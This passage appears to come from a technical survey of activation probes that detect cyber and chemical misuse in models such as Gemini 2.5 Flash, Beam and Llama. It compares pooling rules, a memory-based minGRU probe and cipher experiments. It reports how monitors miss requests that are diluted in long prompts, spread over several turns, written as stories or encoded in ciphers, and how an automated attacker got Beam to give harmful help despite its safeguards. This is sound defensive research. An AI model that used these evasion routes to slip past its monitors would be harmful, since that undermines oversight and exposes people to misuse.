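The weaknesses of the mean and the maximum get much worse as texts get longer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short texts, because training on long ones takes far more computing resources. They then tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts filled with computer code, and on similarly constructed harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

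| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum (three versions) | 0.0% to 0.4% | 7.76% to 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long text too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Rolling-window attention computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest, so text outside that window can't dilute it. Ordinary attention pooling can be diluted. In the invented example above, the eight suspicious tokens gave an attention score of 4.66 among 200 tokens, but they would give −0.98 among 900,000. The same dilution occurs in the model's own attention heads when a few relevant tokens sit among many irrelevant ones.

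Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token text would have a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and a 900,000-token text would have a 59% chance. Real scores aren't independent, but the same tendency probably explains many of the false alarms in the table. The researchers set each threshold on short texts, so a higher threshold might have reduced the false alarms but missed more attacks.

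Attention pooling recovered once its training included long texts, though this took 22 times as much compute. The probe had therefore failed to generalise to long texts, since nothing in the attention formula prevents it from learning to give irrelevant tokens almost no weight. A model's own attention heads could learn the same thing, and how well refusal works amid filler may depend partly on how much long or cluttered text the model's safety training included.

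McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the reverse ranking. Attention and mean pooling were among their best rules, and the maximum and rolling-window rules were less reliable. Their texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long, so dilution was a smaller problem. They also suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The best pooling rule therefore depends on whether the evidence is concentrated or spread out, which a developer may not know in advance.

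Kramár and colleagues kept each harmful request in the long Gemini prompts in one piece, placing it before the code, after it, or just before its last block, so a probe never had to assemble a request from separate parts. Their conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns are a closer test of scattered evidence. The rolling-window attention probe missed 26% of attacks in these conversations, compared with 9% of short single requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier that read the text, missed 14% and 9%. The probe's larger increase is consistent with its ten-token windows losing evidence from earlier turns. But the conversations also differed from the single requests in content, and because they ended in explicit malice, a detector could have caught them without connecting the turns.

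### A probe with its own memory

A probe can avoid choosing a window at all if it learns what to remember. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe for Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI. It keeps a vector $u_t$ and updates it at every token, using a small recurrent network called a minGRU:

$$u_t = (1 - g_t) \odot u_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde{u}_t$$

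The probe computes both the new content $\tilde{u}_t$ and the gate $g_t$ from the current token's activation, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of the gate ranges from 0, which keeps the old memory, to 1, which replaces it with new content. If the probe learns to keep the gate near 0 on filler tokens, evidence from an early word can stay in memory almost unchanged through a long interruption. The running average that He and colleagues use cannot do this, because the weight it gives to earlier tokens decays at a fixed rate.

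Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations. These were typically about 19,000 tokens long, and many were records of AI agents at work. A language model had divided the conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled about a million of the passages as harmful or harmless. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations.

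The researchers measured how much the memory adds by comparing the probe with one that scores each token from its current activation alone. They used a partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10% and is scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe with memory scored 0.884 at locating harmful passages, and the one without scored 0.835. The gap was smaller for deciding whether a conversation contained harm anywhere, at 0.950 against 0.939.

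In the second pair of figures, the probe with no memory judged whole conversations almost as well as the one with memory. A probe with no memory can use earlier text only if the model has already carried information from it into the current activation. Beam's own layers must therefore have gathered much of the evidence, unless most of the harmful conversations contained at least one passage that was plainly harmful by itself. The published results don't distinguish these explanations.

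Carrying evidence forward may also cause false positives. The probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of passages in wholly harmless ones. Earlier text may account for some of this difference, but when the researchers inspected the flagged passages by hand, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. Detection also declined for every method they tested as more text preceded a passage, though passages late in a conversation may differ from early ones in other ways.

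### Harm that a detector can read but refusal does not use

A detector's accuracy depends on whether the model it monitors can decode the text. He et al. applied five ciphers to conversations and ran their existing probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was between 57% and 67%, not far above chance. They then trained copies of the model to read the ciphers and attached the same probes without retraining them. They highlight the resulting AUROC of 98.85%. The top-K probe scored between 97.1% and 98.9% across the five ciphers, compared with 99.9% on plain text.

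So once the model could decode a request, the harm appeared in its activations in much the same form as usual, and the probe was not responding to the surface of the text. The same might be true of scattered requests. If the model can't work out which words belong together, its activations won't contain the harmful meaning and no pooling rule can recover it, although a probe could still react to individual alarming words. However, the ciphers changed characters without changing the distance between words, and the experiment measured detection rather than refusal.

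Alfano and colleagues come closer to comparing detection with refusal. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had repeatedly tried to get harmful help from Beam, and 8.27% of its attempts succeeded despite the model's safeguards. When the researchers replayed the successful conversations, the probe flagged about 93% of them by the end of the model's turn, so unflagged successes made up only 0.56% of all attempts. In the flagged conversations, Beam's activations contained a readable sign of harm, but Beam had still helped.

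Most of the alarms came before the answer began. Beam can write out reasoning before it answers, so the harm may have become clear during that reasoning rather than by the end of the prompt. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, yet for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour the attacker tried, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

In tests on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise harmful requests as stories and kept those that drew harmful replies. Their rolling-window attention probe missed 42% of them. Other probes missed fewer, but the ones that missed fewest also raised far more false alarms elsewhere. In some of the missed cases, signs of harm may have been absent, or present in a form that this probe had not learned to recognise.

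For several reasons, a detector might find harm that refusal does not use. It learns only from examples of misuse, whereas the model also has to learn to be helpful, and a developer can lower the detector's threshold without changing how the model behaves. A detector can also read the output of each MLP layer separately. The model's later layers receive only the residual stream, the running total of earlier outputs, in which one layer's contribution may be harder to pick out. He et al. found that probes on the separate MLP outputs detected chemical-weapons misuse better than probes on the residual stream, by 6.6 to 12 points on their low-false-alarm measure.

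A detector's accuracy also depends on which token positions it reads. Measuring the refusal direction at the generation boundary in effect uses a last-token rule. In the high-stakes experiments, a probe that read only the last token performed consistently poorly, but Mohammad and Bayazıt found the last token slightly better than an average over all tokens for detecting harmful prompts. This may be because it is more useful for a chat model to gather signs of harm before it replies than to gather everything that bears on how much is at stake.

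A detector's success on scattered requests would also be ambiguous because the detector, rather than the model, might have combined the pieces. A probe with memory could store a sign of bleach from one page and a sign of ammonia from another, and raise an alarm even though the model never connected the two. To test whether the model connected them, researchers could run the bleach and ammonia comparison described earlier with a probe that has no pooling or memory and reads a single position after both products have appeared.
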